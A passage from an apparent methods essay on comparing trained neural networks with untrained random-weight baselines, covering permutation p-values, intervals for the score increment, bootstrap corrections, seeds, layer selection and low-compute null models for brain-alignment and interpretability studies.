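If the trained network were another random draw, its score would be equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ ranks. It would come first with probability $1/(B+1)$, which is the smallest possible $p$. The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself. Without it, $p$ would be zero whenever the trained network came first, and a finite number of draws can't justify that. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), most published p-values from tests with shuffled data are too small by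 about one divided by the number of shuffles.

Suppose a trained network has a brain score of 0.21 and 20 untrained networks score between 0.11 and 0.19. None reaches 0.21, so

$$p = \frac{1+0}{20+1} = 0.048.$$

If one of the 20 untrained networks had scored 0.22, $p$ would be 2/21, or 0.095. With 100 untrained networks, the smallest possible $p$ is 0.0099. The test is valid for any number of untrained networks, but with fewer than 19, $p$ cannot be as low as 0.05.

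Testing 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold of 0.05 by 12, would require at least 239 untrained networks. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each untrained network is a single test, so 20 untrained networks are again enough. Gröger and colleagues recommend the same approach for shuffled data, applying each shuffle to all layers and taking the highest score each time.

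The test doesn't measure the size of the effect. In the example, a trained score of 0.90 would also give $p = 0.048$. The test also treats the stimuli and the people as fixed, and it concerns only one trained network. A test that compares several trained networks can have too few of them to reach significance. Leutenegger had five trained and five untrained networks, paired by seed, and tested the differences by reversing their signs in all 32 possible ways. The smallest possible $p$ was 0.031 for a one-sided test and 0.0625 for a two-sided test, so a two-sided result could not have been significant at the usual 0.05 level.

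### The increment and its uncertainty

A p-value should therefore accompany the increment and never replace it. Readers need the trained score, the untrained score, the difference between them and an interval for that difference. With $n_T$ trained and $n_U$ untrained networks, whose scores have standard deviations $s_T$ and $s_U$, the interval is

$$(\bar S_T - \bar S_U) \pm t\,\sqrt{\frac{s_T^2}{n_T} + \frac{s_U^2}{n_U}} .$$

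If five trained networks in the example average 0.21 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the 20 untrained ones average 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the increment is 0.06. The standard error of the difference is 0.0063 and $t$ is about 2.16, so the 95 percent interval runs from 0.046 to 0.074. Such intervals are much wider when there are few untrained networks. Parra had three, which raises $t$ to between 3 and 4.

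This interval covers only variation from the random weights. The result would also vary with a different set of stimuli or people. Bootstrapping estimates that variation by repeatedly drawing stimuli, people or both at random, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the increment each time. Both networks should be scored on the same draw, so that an unusually easy set of stimuli raises both scores and largely cancels out in the increment. Leutenegger did this with stimuli for the disputed advantage of his untrained network in V1, which was 0.030 with an interval of 0.018 to 0.042.

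Drawing both stimuli and people overstates the uncertainty. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, showed that this procedure counts the measurement noise three times. If people contribute a variance of 4, stimuli 9 and noise 2, the true total is 15. Drawing only people gives 4 + 2 = 6, drawing only stimuli gives 9 + 2 = 11, and drawing both gives 4 + 9 + 3 × 2 = 19. Their correction combines the three estimates:

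$$\hat\sigma^2 = 2\,(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{people}} + \hat\sigma^2_{\text{stimuli}}) - \hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}} ,$$

which is 2 × (6 + 11) − 19 = 15 in the example. (The exact formulas include small adjustments for sample size.)

Resampling people is pointless when there are only a few. Nili and colleagues had four, so they resampled only the stimuli, and their conclusions apply only to those four people. With eight people, researchers can reverse the sign of each person's increment at random and see how often the average is at least as large as the real one. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* used such a test with 10,000 random sets of signs. Eight people give only 256 distinct sets, so the smallest possible one-sided $p$ is about 0.004.

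How large an increment is also depends on how much room the untrained network left for improvement:

$$\text{share of the room} = \frac{S_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{untrained}}}{S_{\text{ceiling}} - S_{\text{untrained}}} .$$

If the noise ceiling in the example is 0.40, training closed 0.06/0.25, or 24 percent, of the gap between the untrained network's correlation and the ceiling. Squaring the correlations first, to measure explained variance, lowers the figure to 16 percent, so papers should state which they report. In the odd-one-out task, training closed 27 percent of the gap between the score for dimensions from untrained vision networks and the ceiling.

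Gröger and colleagues use a fraction of the same form for CKA and similar measures. They measure from the score that only 5 percent of shuffled datasets exceed, and they set negative results to zero. An increment should keep its negative values, because training sometimes lowers a score. When the untrained score is close to or above the ceiling, the benchmark can't measure what training added, and the share is unusable because its denominator is tiny or negative.

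### Running the comparison

Trained networks need several seeds, as untrained ones do. *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues, 2020) compared ten trained copies of an image classifier that differed only in their starting weights. All ten were between 84.4 and 85.9 percent accurate, but in the last layer examined, the dissimilarities between images in one copy accounted for only 44 percent of the variance in another's. The figure was 88 percent for the average positions of the ten categories, so the copies differed mostly in how they arranged images within a category. A claim about fine distinctions therefore needs more seeds than a claim about broad categories.

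A single random control can also be misleading. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) disabled randomly chosen attention heads in Pythia 1B as a control. With the first random choice, the score rose from 4 to 36 percent. Eight more random choices gave 8 percent on average and never more than 28. In another model, the first choice was typical. The paper recommends at least five seeds whenever a control has a large or unexpected effect. Untrained networks take so little compute that 20 seeds is a reasonable default, while five is a realistic target for trained ones.

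Preprocessing should be identical for the trained and untrained networks, including image size, centring and the way activity is pooled over positions or words. Values can differ between the networks if the same procedure produces them. For example, the ridge penalty can differ but should come from the same search.

If researchers pick the trained network's best layer and compare it with the untrained network's layer at the same depth, the trained network can appear to score higher even if training made no difference, because the selection inflates only its score. If 12 layers had the same true score and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best would score about 0.033 too high on average. The bias is usually smaller in practice because real layers resemble one another. Averaging over all layers, as Parra did, avoids the problem. Choosing the best layer of each network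 is also fair if researchers use only the fitting data to choose it and compute the final score on held-out data.

Held-out data should share as little as possible with the data used for fitting, which means holding out whole passages, stories or recording sessions. When a model has fitted parts and the claim is about people in general, Schütt and colleagues also hold out people, because otherwise the model's score can reflect quirks of the participants used for fitting.

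A second measure that requires no fitting, such as RSA or CKA, shows whether the increment depends on the regression. Parra's English-trained models led in both regression and RSA on the 243 sentences. If the two measures disagree, as they did for V1, the paper should report both. RSA isn't necessarily more trustworthy, since centring the data can change which network scores higher. Researchers should choose the distance measure and normalization before seeing the scores, and the paper should say whether reasonable alternatives change the sign of the increment.

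### Objections to untrained baselines

Reporting both the untrained and trained scores lets readers see how close the network was to people before training and how much closer it came. The difference between the scores measures what training added. Reporting only that difference would leave out any resemblance that comes from the architecture, which can be genuine because evolution also shaped the brain before any individual learned anything.

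The untrained score also isn't the share of the trained score that comes from architecture. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) measured how much networks' representations overlap in which inputs they place close together. Across nine families of language models, the overlap was 0.4 to 0.8 between untrained networks from the same family and about 0.35 between untrained networks from different families. Between pretrained and untrained networks, it was only 0.2 to 0.4. This suggests that architecture gives the representations a characteristic arrangement, but training replaces much of it.

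Another objection is that a random network is easy to beat. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* agrees, and uses a tiny network to show what comparing against one can't settle. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off either unit alone leaves the behaviour unchanged. An explanation that mentions only A therefore fits as well as one that mentions only B, and a comparison with random networks would not help to choose between them. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 does help, because the output becomes 1, whereas an explanation based on B alone predicts 0.

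An untrained network is an easy baseline to beat, but it is still worth using as long as published results fail to beat it. The probes for drug-likeness and for the sentiment of film reviews looked convincing until researchers ran them on networks with random weights. If a trained network beats this baseline, researchers should then compare it with simple features and with a network trained on unrelated data, which are harder to beat. Exploratory work is a reasonable exception, since its purpose is to suggest hypotheses rather than test them.

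Full randomization can make the null model too weak. If its weights are badly scaled, it may respond almost identically to every stimulus, and almost any trained network would beat it. The remedy is to test at least two initializations, the developers' own and one scaled to match the trained weights, and to treat the trained network's advantage as uncertain if the two give different results.

A random network can also be too strong a baseline for some purposes. As Heap and colleagues point out, an SAE that finds features in a random network may be correctly describing a simple computation the network performs, such as passing on the sparse structure of the input. The features would then be real, and the only mistake would be to infer that the model learned them.

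### Cheap baselines for large models

Most of the null models don't require retraining a large model several times, which most researchers can't do. An untrained network needs only a new set of random weights and one run through the stimuli. Nalagatla and colleagues did this for models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters. On their measure of how well single units separate concepts, the untrained versions scored 0.603 to 0.679 and the trained ones 0.763 to 0.844.

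*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists options that take even less compute: shuffling the labels, reinitializing one block, or rotating a layer's activity at random. Rotation mixes all the units together but keeps the distances between stimuli. It is a good null for claims about single units, because a concept that had its own unit should no longer have one after the rotation. It is useless for linear probes and ridge regression, which give the same score before and after a rotation if nothing rescales the units in between. Resampling the data also takes little compute, because it can reuse stored activity.

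Untrained baselines take more compute for SAEs than for most methods, because each untrained network needs its own SAE. If researchers can run only a few random networks, it's better to show every score than to report a p-value, which can't be small with so few networks. Training on unrelated data also takes a lot of compute. Researchers can use small models to test whether the content of the data matters, as Parra did, though the result may not hold for much larger models. Researchers who need checkpoints can use a model family whose checkpoints are public, such as Pythia.

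Developers often release only a model's final weights. If the code is public, its default initialization is usually the best substitute for the original starting weights. Another option is to redraw the weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, as *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* did for the language model. With this method, layer-normalization gains should stay at 1. A third option is to use random weights at the same scale as the trained ones, which doesn't require knowing how the model was initialized.

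None of these reproduces the true starting point, so it's best to report a range of untrained scores. It's also useful to report the full trained and untrained scores. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* measured the cosine of the smallest angle between two sets of directions in the models' activity when the input was noise. The cosine was 0.745 to 0.987 in the trained models and 0.615 to 0.736 in models with random weights. The paper concludes that the high values come from trained weights and are not a generic property of the architecture. But in one model, the cosine fell only from 0.745 to 0.669, so random weights produced 90 percent of the trained value.

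If a company keeps even the final weights private, researchers can't measure an untrained baseline. They can still compare the model's answers with answers derived from word co-occurrence vectors, or study an open model of similar design. A paper that applies the open model's results to the private one should state that this is an assumption.
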